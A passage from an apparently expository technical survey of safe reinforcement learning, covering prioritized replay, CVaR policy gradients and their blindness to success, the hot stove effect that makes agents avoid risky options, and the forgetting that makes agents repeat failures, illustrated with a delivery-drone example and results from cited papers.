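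Suppose 2% of a buffer consists of key experiences, and a high-error subset of 500 transitions contains 60 of them, or 12%. The KER is the difference, 0.10. If the 60 have an average TD error of 8 and the other 440 an average of 1, key experiences contribute 480 of the total error of 920 that drives learning in this subset, so the KTC is 0.52.

| | Chemical leak | Wildfire |
|---|---|---|
| Most key experiences | Corrections and avoidance | Successes and near-successes |
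| Success with prioritized instead of uniform replay | 8–15% higher | 2–5 times as high |
| Rank correlation between success and KER | 0.37 | 0.70 |

Prioritized replay helped in both tasks, but far more in the wildfire task, where uniform sampling often missed the few successful interceptions. Across settings, the rank correlation between KER and success rate was moderate in the leak task and strong in the wildfire task. In the leak task, neither the number of learners nor the UCR had any noticeable correlation with success, and adding learners mainly increased energy use.

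A high KTC did not guarantee success, particularly in the wildfire task. KTC is only a share, so three transitions with very large errors could dominate the subset while leaving most of the task uncovered.

The comparison of prioritized with uniform replay kept K and b fixed, so it shows that replaying transitions with large errors helped. The evidence that key experiences were the reason is only correlational. Each data point is one combination of K and b, and minibatch size can also affect learning in other ways, for example by making updates less noisy. The researchers also measured the correlation late in training, so the cause could run the other way. A team that has learned to intercept fires records more successes, which changes what there is to replay. KER subtracts the share of key experiences in the buffer, but this may not remove the whole effect. A stronger test would keep K and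 b fixed and add or remove key experiences, much as the Delft group did with synthetic transitions.

### Training only on the worst outcomes

Some risk-averse methods choose whole episodes by their outcome instead of choosing single transitions. They maximize CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. If returns vary continuously, this is

CVaR = E[R | R ≤ q]

where R is the return of an episode and q is the α-quantile, the return that a fraction α of episodes do not exceed. If many episodes have exactly the return q, only enough of them count to make up the fraction α.

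For the drone's shortcut and α = 0.05, the worst 50 of every 1,000 trips consist on average of two crashes and 48 safe trips:

CVaR(shortcut) = [2 × (10 − L) + 48 × 10] / 50 = 10 − 0.04 × L

The shortcut's CVaR is −390 for L = 10,000 and −70 for L = 2,000. The long route always returns 5, so its CVaR is 5. Under CVaR, the drone should avoid the shortcut whenever L exceeds 125, instead of 2,500. In this example, looking only at the worst 5% of outcomes has the same effect as making the crash penalty 20 times as large.

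The usual way to maximize CVaR is a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly to change the probabilities of its actions. The agent runs N episodes, estimates the quantile q from them and computes

∇CVaR ≈ (1 / αN) × Σ (Rᵢ − q) × ∇ log π(i)

The sum includes only episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q, and log π(i) is the sum of the log-probabilities of all actions in episode i. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, at most 20 episodes affect the update and the rest are wasted.

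The factor Rᵢ − q is never positive, so the update can make the actions in bad episodes less likely but never directly makes the actions in good episodes more likely.

When failures are rare, a method designed for caution can also push the drone toward the shortcut. Suppose a batch contains 390 shortcut trips and ten long ones. There is a 46% chance that none of the 390 ends in a crash. If none does, the worst 20 trips are the ten long ones, which return 5, and ten shortcut trips, which return 10. The quantile is 10, so only the long trips have a nonzero factor, and the update makes the long route less likely. A crash in a later batch pushes much harder in the other direction, so the updates are right on average, but the drone has to crash to get the correction. If the crash-free batch contained 20 or more long trips, the worst 20 would all return 5 and the update would be zero.

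### Blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) showed that such zero updates can stop learning altogether. In the paper's maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A short path leads through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. When the guard is there, the agent loses an average of 32 points, sometimes far more. The short path has the better average return, but a longer path around the guard has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

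| Method | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CVaR with a learned distribution of returns | −32 | −32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' method | 2 | −7 |

The ordinary agent took the short path and sometimes lost many points. The CVaR agent learned to avoid the guard but never learned to reach the target, so it lost 32 points every time. At one point in training, it found the long path by chance in up to half of its episodes. But none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so none affected the policy. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success." An agent that learned the whole distribution of returns for each action, instead of the average, failed in the same way.

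Learning stopped because the worst episodes all had the same return. A policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its episodes have identical returns. When β is larger than α, the episodes the method uses usually all lie on this barrier. Each of them has Rᵢ = q, so its factor is zero, and the method discards every better episode.

The theorem bounds the probability that the agent escapes within n updates:

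P(escape) ≤ n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

To escape, the agent needs a batch in which q lies above the barrier. This requires at least a fraction 1 − α of the episodes to do better than the barrier, although the expected fraction is only 1 − β. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value, bounds the probability of such a batch by e^(−2N(β − α)²). In any other batch, the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, so the probability is the same for the next batch. Summing over n batches gives the bound.

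With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping within a million updates is at most about one in 80 million. Larger batches reduce this chance further because their worst 5% represents the policy's true tail more accurately. But for β = 0.10, the bound exceeds 1 after eight updates, so it no longer limits the probability. The theorem also assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. Many optimizers keep changing the policy for a while because of momentum from earlier updates, though this did not help the agent escape in the maze.

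The remedy starts from the fact that an episode can go badly because of the agent's behavior or because of the conditions it met. Training should include bad conditions without excluding good behavior. Greenberg and colleagues therefore begin with all episodes and gradually narrow the selection to the worst fraction α. At update m of M, they use the worst fraction

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m / (0.8 × M))

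This reaches α after 80% of training. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions lead to low returns and makes them more frequent, for instance by placing guards in the maze more often. Importance weights correct for the changed frequencies.

Both parts were necessary in the maze. With the sampler alone, the agent still overlooked the long path. With the gradual narrowing alone, it found the long path but came to prefer the short one, and it had stopped trying the long path by the time the method focused on the worst outcomes.

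The combined method also did well in two other simulations. In one, a car had to follow an erratic driver who braked hard in about 4% of episodes. The average cost of the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than with the baselines, and the car avoided the rare collisions that occurred with the ordinary policy gradient. In the other, an agent assigned servers to handle user requests, which surged about once in 72 episodes. The plain CVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times. The combined method usually kept five and added more when needed. Its worst-case cost was 17% lower than the plain CVaR agent's, and its average cost was 33% lower.

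These results require control over at least some of the training conditions. A simulator can add guards or make a driver brake, but an operator of real drones cannot produce a gust of wind on demand. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, also warn that an agent that starts by training on all episodes can get stuck with the policy that is best on average.

They propose keeping every episode but reducing any return above a cap C to C, then maximizing the ordinary average. They prove that this gives an optimal CVaR policy if C is the α-quantile of the returns under such a policy. For the drone with L = 10,000, the best policy takes the long route, so the cap is 5. A safe shortcut trip also counts as 5, and the occasional crash lowers the shortcut's average to about −15. A crash-free batch no longer pushes the drone toward the shortcut, because all its returns are equal. In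 practice, the designer does not know the right cap and has to estimate it during training.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the discarded data differently. They add a term that estimates the quantiles of the return step by step, much as Q-learning estimates the average return, so every transition contributes. They tested the method on a similar maze with α = 0.1 and batches of 20 episodes, where plain CVaR training uses only two episodes per batch. Over ten runs, plain CVaR training failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping earned high returns but did not always settle on the safe path. The new method settled on it quickly and reliably.

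The risky square in that maze gave a highly variable reward on every visit, so the agent had many chances to notice the danger. A crash that happens once in 500 trips is harder to notice. These methods make better use of the episodes an agent has, but if a batch of 400 trips contains no crash, using every trip won't help the agent discover one.

### Are failures always the most useful data?

Failures are most useful once an agent performs its task reliably and loses reward mainly to hazards it has not yet located, as in the later stage of the chemical-leak task. In the wildfire task and the guarded maze, the agents had plenty of bad outcomes and needed to learn from their successes. A rule that favors failures throughout training would therefore be wrong for some tasks and right for only part of training in others.

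The most useful part of a failed flight may come before the crash. If a drone can no longer avoid a power line during its last 15 steps, those transitions show what the mistake led to but contain no decision that could have prevented the crash. That decision came earlier, in a danger state from which the drone could still turn away. To learn what it should have done there, the drone needs examples of flights that reached a similar state and didn't crash.

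The drone also needs records of safe trips to judge how often the shortcut fails. With L = 2,000, it should accept two crashes in 1,000 trips but not two in ten, and it cannot distinguish these cases using crash records alone.

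## Why do agents stop exploring regions that might be dangerous?

A learning agent observes the results only of actions it takes, so it tends to correct overestimates of an action's value but not underestimates. If the drone overestimates the value of the shortcut, it keeps taking the shortcut, and eventually a crash corrects the estimate. If it underestimates the value, it takes the long route and never makes the safe trips that would correct the error.

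Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after a cat that has burned itself on a hot stove and will not jump on a cold one either (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). Denrell and March were writing about people and organizations, and argued that learning alone can produce behavior often attributed to a dislike of risk or change, because a learner that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

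### One crash on the shortcut

With L = 2,000, the shortcut is worth 6 per trip and the long route 5. Suppose the drone keeps an average of its rewards on the shortcut and leaves it once that average falls below 5. If it crashes on trip 50, the average is

(50 × 10 − 2,000) / 50 = −30

After one crash in n trips, the average is 10 − 2,000/n, which is above 5 only if n is more than 400. The drone would need about 350 more trips on the shortcut without a crash before it preferred that route again, but it won't make those trips while it prefers the alternative.

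A first crash anywhere before trip 400 also makes the drone abandon the shortcut, even though it is the better route. The probability of this is 1 − 0.998³⁹⁹, or 55%. The full probability of abandonment is higher, because a second crash before trip 800 or a third before trip 1,200 is also enough. For a drone that could fly forever, a standard result about random walks implies that the probability of never abandoning the shortcut equals the shortcut's true advantage over the long route divided by its advantage on a safe trip. That is (6 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 20%, so the drone has an 80% chance of eventually giving up the better route.

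Random exploration helps, but slowly. A drone that picks a route at random on 5% of its trips still flies the shortcut on 2.5% of them. At that rate, it takes 14,000 trips to fly the shortcut 350 times, and there is a 50% chance of another crash during those 350 flights.

With L = 10,000, the same rule works well because the shortcut is worth −10 and the first crash makes the drone leave it 98% of the time. A crash on trip 50 brings the average to −190 instead of −30, but both are far below 5, so the drone behaves the same way whether leaving is right or a mistake.

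### Sampling less is enough to cause the bias

A drone that keeps exploring at random will eventually have an accurate estimate. Until then, its estimate is too low on average. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proved this for learners that try an option less often after a bad start but never avoid it completely.

Suppose a learner tries an option k times and gets an average reward of x̄. It then tries the option n more times, where n is larger if x̄ was higher, and averages all k + n rewards. If the option's true value is u, the later trials have an expected average of u. The expected value of the final average A is therefore

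E[A] = E[(k x̄ + n u) / (k + n)] = u + k × Cov(x̄, 1/(k + n))

A higher x̄ leads to a larger n and a smaller 1/(k + n), so the covariance is negative and the final average is too low in expectation. This holds for any distribution of rewards.

In Denrell's example, an option has a true value of 0. The learner tries it twice, then takes ten more trials if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. In expectation, a first average of 1 shrinks to 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the final average is expected to be −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

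The same thing happens to the drone with L = 2,000. Suppose it flies the shortcut 50 times, then 350 more if it has not crashed, but only ten more if it has. Its expected final average for the shortcut is 3.4. Every drone keeps sampling and calculates its average correctly, yet when these averages are themselves averaged over many drones, the shortcut looks worse than the long route.

Bayesian learners, which combine the evidence with a prior belief and give small samples less weight, avoid part of the problem. Their final beliefs average out to the prior mean, because a rational learner cannot expect new evidence to move its belief in a predictable direction. But Denrell proved that, with normal distributions, most of these learners still end up below that mean. In his simulations of the two-trial example, 53% ended up below it when the reward noise had the same variance as the prior, and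 58% did when the noise had five times that variance. The low beliefs are based on few trials and stay moderate, so a smaller number of more extreme high beliefs balances them.

Denrell's earlier *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) found that even an optimal learning policy can lead to a preference for a sure reward over a risky one with the same average, if the risky rewards are symmetric. If they are skewed toward rare large losses, as the drone's are, the learner may come to prefer the risk instead. At L = 2,500, the two routes are equally good, and a single crash before trip 500 makes the drone leave the shortcut. Yet for roughly the first 350 trips, more than half of all drones would not have crashed and would still be flying it. A group of such drones would therefore look reckless early on and overcautious later, even though they learn the same way throughout.

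### How avoidance spreads to safe states

With function approximation, a crash on one route also lowers the estimates for similar routes. In the simplest case, each route has a list of features φ, and its value is a weighted sum of them. A TD error δ on route A then changes the estimate for route B by

ΔQ(B) = η δ × φ(A)·φ(B)

where the last term is the sum of the products of matching features. For a neural network, the formula holds approximately for small updates, with the gradients of the two estimates in place of the features.

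Suppose a drone values two shortcuts, A and B, at 10 each. Each shortcut has a feature for low altitude, which they share, and one for its own location, all equal to 1. A crash on A with L = 2,000 gives a TD error of −2,000. At a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate for A drops by 40 to −30. The estimate for B drops by 20 to −10 because B shares the low-altitude feature, so the drone now avoids B even though it has never had a bad flight there.

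*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) describes a grid world where an agent had to cross an island without stepping into water. Water ended the episode with a penalty, and only the goal gave a reward. A standard deep Q-learning agent came to assign low values to all states, including safe ones, and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. When the researchers added each square's distance to the nearest water to the input, the agent learned to value safe squares more highly than risky ones and reached the goal. The penalty was the same in both cases, so the difference was whether the network could tell dangerous squares from safe ones.

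Agents can also become too cautious because some popular robot-control algorithms deliberately use a low estimate of each action's value to guard against overestimation. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) describes how this causes "pessimistic underexploration," in which the policy concentrates on the actions where the low estimate is highest and stops trying distant actions that might be better. Overestimates, by contrast, get corrected because they lead the agent to try the action.

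Safety methods can similarly reduce performance. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) tested a safety critic, a network that rejects actions it predicts to be dangerous, on a simulated running robot. The critic reduced falls during training from 152 to 63, but final speed also dropped, from 7.7 to 5.1. With a method that limited CVaR, the robot fell 14 times but barely moved, with a speed of 0.03. Stachowicz and Levine attribute that result to unstable training, so it is not clear evidence of excessive caution. Mani and colleagues tightened the safety requirement in two tasks by starting with a larger multiplier or lowering the cost limit. All the agents they tested then had fewer failures during training and lower final rewards.

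### Experiments with people

*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) tested whether people who learn to avoid dangerous options also avoid safe ones. In a computer game, 101 people collected honey from hives. A hive with friendly bees paid 2 cents, and one with dangerous bees cost 10 cents. Four of the 16 bee varieties were dangerous, and players could recognize them only by a combination of two features, such as spots and double wings. Half the features were irrelevant. One group learned what was in a hive only by trying it, while the other also learned what was in the hives it avoided.

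In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. People in the first group more often relied on a single feature, for example avoiding all spotted bees, including the friendly ones. They also estimated that 36% of hives were dangerous, while the second group estimated 28%, though this difference was only marginally significant. The second group, which was better informed, did not earn significantly more, partly because a few of its members tried almost every hive.

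Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a model that learns which features to attend to. The model developed a lasting bias when it received feedback only on hives it tried. When it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives, the bias disappeared. The bias therefore came from which outcomes the model observed, not how many.

Age may also affect how much an agent explores. According to *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, young children explored more than adults in a task of this type and learned its true structure better.

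Evidence for the basic hot stove effect in people is weaker. Rich and Gureckis note that it has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert found that the typical participant did not become risk averse when the options' payoffs changed over time. But in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) found a small effect in the expected direction. Participants chose between a sure 250 points and a 50% chance of 500. Those who saw only the result of their own choice took the gamble 38% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw both results.

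In another version, the chance of winning the 500 points rose steadily from 1% to 100%. Over the second half, when the gamble was the better choice, people took it 44% of the time if they saw only the results of the options they chose, and 52% if they saw the results of both options. Even with full information, people adapted faster when a good gamble got worse than when a bad one improved. Konstantinidis and colleagues concluded that the hot stove effect could not be the only cause of the delay in switching to the improved gamble.

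People can also be too willing to take a risk when the loss is rare. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023), participants chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, which have the same average. Although they saw the results of both options after every choice, they took the gamble 79% of the time in the second half of the experiment. This pattern fits a model in which people recall only three past outcomes, because a random sample of three contains no large loss 73% of the time and the gamble usually looks harmless. Participants gave a rare outcome more weight when it was also the most extreme one in the experiment, but they still underweighted it.

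### When is avoidance a mistake?

Agents are often right not to explore regions that might be dangerous. Most methods for balancing exploration against reward assume that later gains can make up for early losses. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption fails if an early loss kills the learner before it can use what it has learned.

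For the drone, the right decision after a crash depends on how many trips remain. Suppose L = 2,000 and the operator initially considers two crash rates equally likely. At 1 in 500, the shortcut earns 1 more per trip than the long route, and at 1 in 50 it earns 35 less. One crash in the first 50 trips raises the probability of the worse rate to 80%. The operator could then test the shortcut until the drone crashes again or completes 350 more trips safely. If the true rate is 1 in 50, the test loses about 1,750 on average. If it is 1 in 500, the shortcut passes half the time, and every later trip earns 1 more. The test is worthwhile only if about 14,000 or more trips remain afterwards, so it makes sense for a company planning 100,000 deliveries but not for one planning 1,000.

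This calculation assumes that the operator can replace the drone. If it can't be replaced, a crash also costs the income from all remaining trips, so the operator should fly the shortcut only on about the last 90 trips, even if the crash rate is known to be 1 in 500.

Avoiding a region is a mistake if more evidence about it would be worth more than the expected loss from gathering that evidence. Otherwise avoidance is prudent, even if the region later turns out to be safe. An evaluator can't tell which is the case from the agent's behavior and failure count alone. They also need to know how much evidence the agent already has about the region, how many future decisions more evidence would improve, and whether the agent could survive being wrong.

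Mahajan and colleagues proposed reducing caution as uncertainty falls. Their simulated agent learns ordinary values and, separately, a fear of states where it has been hurt. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets how strongly fear affects its actions. In a grid world with painful squares, a fixed ω of 0.5 reduced the pain the agent suffered but made it take longer to reach the goal. At 0.9, it suffered more pain and took longer still, because it wandered looking for a painless way to the reward. A flexible ω, which rose and fell with the average size of recent TD errors, was nearly as safe as 0.5 and much faster.

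An experiment also tested the idea on 28 people, who had to touch or withdraw from virtual jellyfish to avoid painful shocks. Direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no significant effect, but a model with flexible caution fitted the data better than one with fixed caution. However, recent TD errors are a poor guide to rare dangers. After a run of safe trips that the drone predicts correctly, the errors are close to zero and caution disappears, even though the crash rate is as uncertain as before.

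### Waiting longer and learning from other flights

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the hot stove effect but also makes learners stay longer with bad options. If the drone flies the shortcut 1,000 times before comparing the averages, it will wrongly reject the shortcut only 32% of the time when L = 2,000. But when L = 10,000, those 1,000 flights lose an average of 15,000 compared with taking the long route.

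Showing an agent the outcomes of options it didn't take removes the asymmetry, as in the full-feedback group of the honey experiment. A drone could use records from other drones or from a simulator, but someone still has to fly the real route or build a simulator that models its hazards correctly. Participants in Mason and colleagues' study had full information and still neglected the rare loss, so a learner must also give rare failures their proper weight.

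Optimism is a common way to encourage exploration. The agent starts with high estimates for unfamiliar actions, or prefers actions whose value might be high, and lowers any estimates that experience shows are too high. For a dangerous action, that experience may be a crash. One compromise is to be optimistic only where the agent can undo a mistake, such as on a new route in open air with room to turn back, and pessimistic elsewhere. This requires a reliable way to recognize reversible states. The agent would also never test the shortcut, where a crash is irreversible, so it could not correct a wrong estimate there.

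### Widening the limits gradually

Stachowicz and Levine developed RACER for off-road driving, where the fastest policy keeps the car close to losing control. The car starts at low speeds, which are usually safe, and the algorithm raises the speed limit as the evidence improves.

RACER trains several networks, each of which predicts a distribution of returns, and chooses actions by the CVaR of the combined distribution. The networks usually agree about familiar actions and disagree about unfamiliar ones, and disagreement lowers the CVaR. For example, suppose four of five networks predict that a drone flight is sure to return 10, while the fifth predicts a 10% chance of a crash with L = 2,000. The combined distribution has a 2% chance of a crash, so the average of its worst 5% is

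[2 × (−1,990) + 3 × 10] / 5 = −790

The five separate CVaRs average −390. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the combined figure is never higher than this average. The same CVaR controls the speed limit, which rises only while the networks' uncertainty about driving faster is low. An additional training term raises their uncertainty about actions beyond the limit.

They first tested RACER on a real car at one-tenth scale. It had two failures during training, both at low speed, while a system based on a standard algorithm had four, two of them above 2 meters per second. RACER's car was also faster at the end, at 3.3 against 2.9 meters per second. With so few failures, the difference could easily be chance. The simulated experiments, with five runs of 250,000 steps per method, provide stronger evidence:

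| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 287 | 5.9 | 363 | 4.2 |
| Multiplier on failures | 273 | 5.9 | 315 | 4.2 |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.9 | 265 | 4.0 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.8 | 100 | 4.6 |
| RACER without extra handling of uncertainty | 122 | 6.1 | 165 | 4.6 |
| RACER without gradual limits | 108 | 6.9 | 152 | 4.7 |

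RACER had about a quarter as many rollovers as the standard algorithm and still learned to drive faster. Its handling of uncertainty and its gradual limits both reduced rollovers. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that fewer failures may also make the other returns easier to learn, because the networks use less of their capacity on extreme outcomes. Speed was highest when the policy considered roughly the worst 10% of returns and fell sharply when a more cautious policy focused on the worst 5% or less.

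These failures were neither very rare nor very costly. The standard algorithm rolled the simulated car about once every 900 steps, and a rollover ended the episode with a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. RACER also needs some actions that are safe from the start, and what the car learns at low speed must remain useful at higher speeds. A drone could approach the shortcut this way if flying slowly made a crash less likely, but not if the danger were a sudden gust that is equally bad at any speed. Networks trained on 300 safe trips may also all give the shortcut a value of 10. Differences between their estimates can reveal unfamiliar actions, but may not reveal a rare danger on a familiar route.

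Mani and colleagues try to stop avoidance from spreading by helping the agent distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. A separate network predicts how many steps remain before the next failure, and the agent receives this prediction as part of its input. In a simulated driving task, adding the network to one constrained method raised the success rate from 9% to 47% and cut the total cost of collisions during training by about a quarter. Several other methods also improved, though results varied widely between runs.

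Mani and colleagues train the network on past episodes, labeling each state with the number of steps to the failure that followed, or as safe if the episode had no failure. At one crash per 500 flights, nearly all labels would be "safe," and the rest would come from a handful of crashes. For some algorithms, they also discard data from older policies, so a drone that had stopped crashing would eventually have no crash data left to learn from.

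## Why do agents repeat failures they had learned to avoid?

A drone that avoids the shortcut stops recording crashes. If it keeps training, its success can undo itself:

1. The drone crashes, and training on the crash lowers the shortcut's estimated value.
2. The drone switches to the long route, so its new transitions contain no crashes.
3. The new transitions gradually push the old ones, including the crash, out of the replay buffer.
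4. Training on the remaining data keeps changing the network, and the estimate for the shortcut drifts.
5. If the estimate rises above that of the long route, the drone takes the shortcut again and eventually crashes.

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes this cycle, in which an agent must repeat a failure from time to time or it will forget that the failure is bad. The cycle is named after Sisyphus, who had to push the same boulder up a hill forever.

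### Why a network forgets and a table does not

When the drone's estimates are stored in a table, the entry for the shortcut changes only when the drone flies the shortcut. In a neural network, all estimates share the same weights, so trips on the long route can also change the estimate for the shortcut.

Suppose the drone can shorten the long route slightly without added danger. Saving one minute raises the reward from 5 to 6, and saving two raises it to 7. The shortcut saves five minutes. A straight line fitted to the safe trips predicts a reward of 10 for the shortcut, which is the actual reward for a shortcut trip without a crash. Crashes in the training data lower that prediction. Once the crashes are gone from the data, training raises it back to 10 and the drone flies the shortcut again. A neural network is more flexible than a line and could fit the safe trips while still predicting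 a low reward for the shortcut, but nothing in the remaining data would keep that prediction low.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a deep Q-network (the type of agent Mnih and colleagues trained on Atari games) learned to act in one room of a small grid world and then moved to a second. Its performance in the first room collapsed. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) linked the same kind of interference to slow learning and performance plateaus within single games.

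A table's estimate can also rise again after a crash if the agent keeps exploring with a fixed learning rate. With L = 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.01, one crash lowered the drone's estimate from 10 to −90. Each safe shortcut trip then closes 1% of the gap to 10, so about 300 such trips bring the estimate back above 5. The drone has a 55% chance of completing that many without another crash. A table that averages all rewards avoids this problem because old crashes count as much as recent trips.

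Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, proposed a test to distinguish forgetting from justified changes in a learner's predictions. They train the learner on outcomes sampled from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new, so if the predictions change on average, the learner has lost information. They proved that exact Bayesian learners pass this test. Networks trained by gradient descent failed it, even when the source of the data never changed. However, in their regression experiments, networks learned most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting, so eliminating it could slow learning.

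### How long a crash stays in the buffer

As in the earlier calculation, an agent that makes one update per step with minibatches of 32 replays a crash about 32 times before the buffer overwrites it, whatever the buffer's size. With u updates per step and minibatches of size b, a first-in, first-out buffer of N transitions gives an average of

N × u × b × (1/N) = u × b

With one update every four steps, the agent replays a crash only eight times. A larger buffer spreads the same number of replays over a longer period. For a drone that records 48 transitions per second and makes one update per step:

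| Buffer size | Flight time until the buffer overwrites a crash | Average replays of the crash | Average time between replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 35 minutes | 32 | 1 minute |
| 1 million | 5.8 hours | 32 | 11 minutes |
| 10 million | 58 hours | 32 | 1.8 hours |

Lipton and colleagues expected agents to forget even if they sampled uniformly from everything they had experienced, because failures become a vanishing share of the data. Between steps T₁ and T₂, such an agent replays an old transition about b × ln(T₂/T₁) times, where b is the number of transitions it replays per step. It therefore keeps replaying an old crash, but less and less often. With b = 32, the agent replays a crash from step one million about 22 times over the next million steps, 22 times over the two million after that, and 22 times over the following four million.

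A larger buffer can still make crashes much rarer, though it doesn't eliminate them. In the earlier simple case, where each trip is one transition, suppose the drone avoids the shortcut exactly as long as its buffer contains a crash. Once the crash drops out of the buffer, the drone flies the shortcut about 500 times before crashing again. It therefore crashes about once every 10,500 trips with a buffer of 10,000 trips, and about once every 100,500 trips with a buffer of 100,000.

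Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) observed such a delay in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. One algorithm, SAC, had a buffer of a million transitions and kept its skill at the first task until about step 1.25 million, when newer data had replaced half of that task's data in the buffer. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the skill soon after training moved to the second task. When the researchers mixed the four tasks throughout training, each algorithm learned them about as well as it had separately, so the networks were large enough to hold all four skills.

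### Repeated falls in two simple tasks

Lipton and colleagues designed a task called Adventure Seeker to provoke the cycle. A player stands on a hill whose positions run from 0 to 1, and starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn, the agent moves the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of a similar size. The reward equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs to the right. If the player goes past either edge, it falls and the episode ends. The best policy is to climb toward the top and step back whenever the edge is too close.

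A deep Q-network quickly learned a policy close to this one. With further training, it alternated between that policy and one that always moved right, which takes the player off the hill after about 50 turns on average. The number of falls per turn soon settled at a level that more training did not reduce. As with the trimmed routes, rewards on safe ground make going farther look better.

In Cart-Pole, a classic test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the screen. A perfect policy never fails, yet the deep Q-network again settled into a constant failure rate, typically failing 4,000 to 5,000 times in total.

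Neither task had a large penalty for failure, which only ended the episode and its rewards. *Combating Reinforcement Learning’s Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018), a revised version of the paper, argues that a large penalty would not solve the problem, because the penalty stops influencing the network once the failures leave the buffer.

They also tried sampling failures more often than other transitions, but the agent did no better. The extra sampling should have helped if a lack of failure data were the whole cause. They had more success with a second network that predicts imminent failure.

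### Swings in a Pong agent's behavior

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied relapses under a large penalty in the video game Pong. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen, and made the penalty larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode. The agent used A3C, which adjusts action probabilities directly and keeps no replay buffer. A separate system blocked the forbidden moves, but the agent still received the penalty for attempting them.

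The researchers then measured how often the agent attempted a forbidden move in the long run. To find out whether continued learning or random action choice was responsible, they switched each of them off:

| Action choice | Learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random, according to the policy's probabilities | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| Random, according to the policy's probabilities | Off (learning rate zero) | 0.003 |
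| Always the most probable action | Off (learning rate zero) | 0 |

The agent that acted partly at random attempted a forbidden move in about one in 83 episodes while it was learning and one in 333 once learning was switched off. When learning continued without the randomness, the rate rose to one in 13. Randomness may help because an agent that sometimes acts at random tries a forbidden move while its probability is still low, and the penalty pushes the probability back down. An agent that always takes the most probable action isn't penalized for a forbidden move until that move has become the most probable one.

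Setting the learning rate to zero also freezes the policy, so the low failure rates may partly reflect when the researchers froze it. Their other measurement avoids this problem. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability of a forbidden action kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. When the probability was near 10⁻⁹, the agent would almost never attempt the action, so it would receive no penalty to reinforce avoiding it. Once the probability rose to 0.3, the agent would soon attempt the action again.

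### Other possible causes

The Pong results show that continued learning causes most of the relapses, but not that missing failure data is the reason. Training could be unstable for some other reason, and setting the learning rate to zero would stop that instability too.

The "forked tandem" experiment, from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tests more directly whether a good policy can deteriorate when it trains on its own data. Researchers copy a trained agent and freeze the original, which continues to act while the copy trains only on the resulting data. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues report in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) that the copy can become unstable and even collapse. It starts with a good policy and receives good data, but it never experiences the results of its own new mistakes. An ordinary agent does, so it can recover, but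 in a hazardous task it may lose a drone each time it corrects a mistake.

Schaul and colleagues also found a source of instability that does not depend on failures being missing from the training data. In a typical Atari run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states, and in about 5% even late in training, when performance had stopped improving. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines this "churn" as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states that were not in the minibatch. The churn continued when Schaul and colleagues kept the source of the data constant, and fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model.

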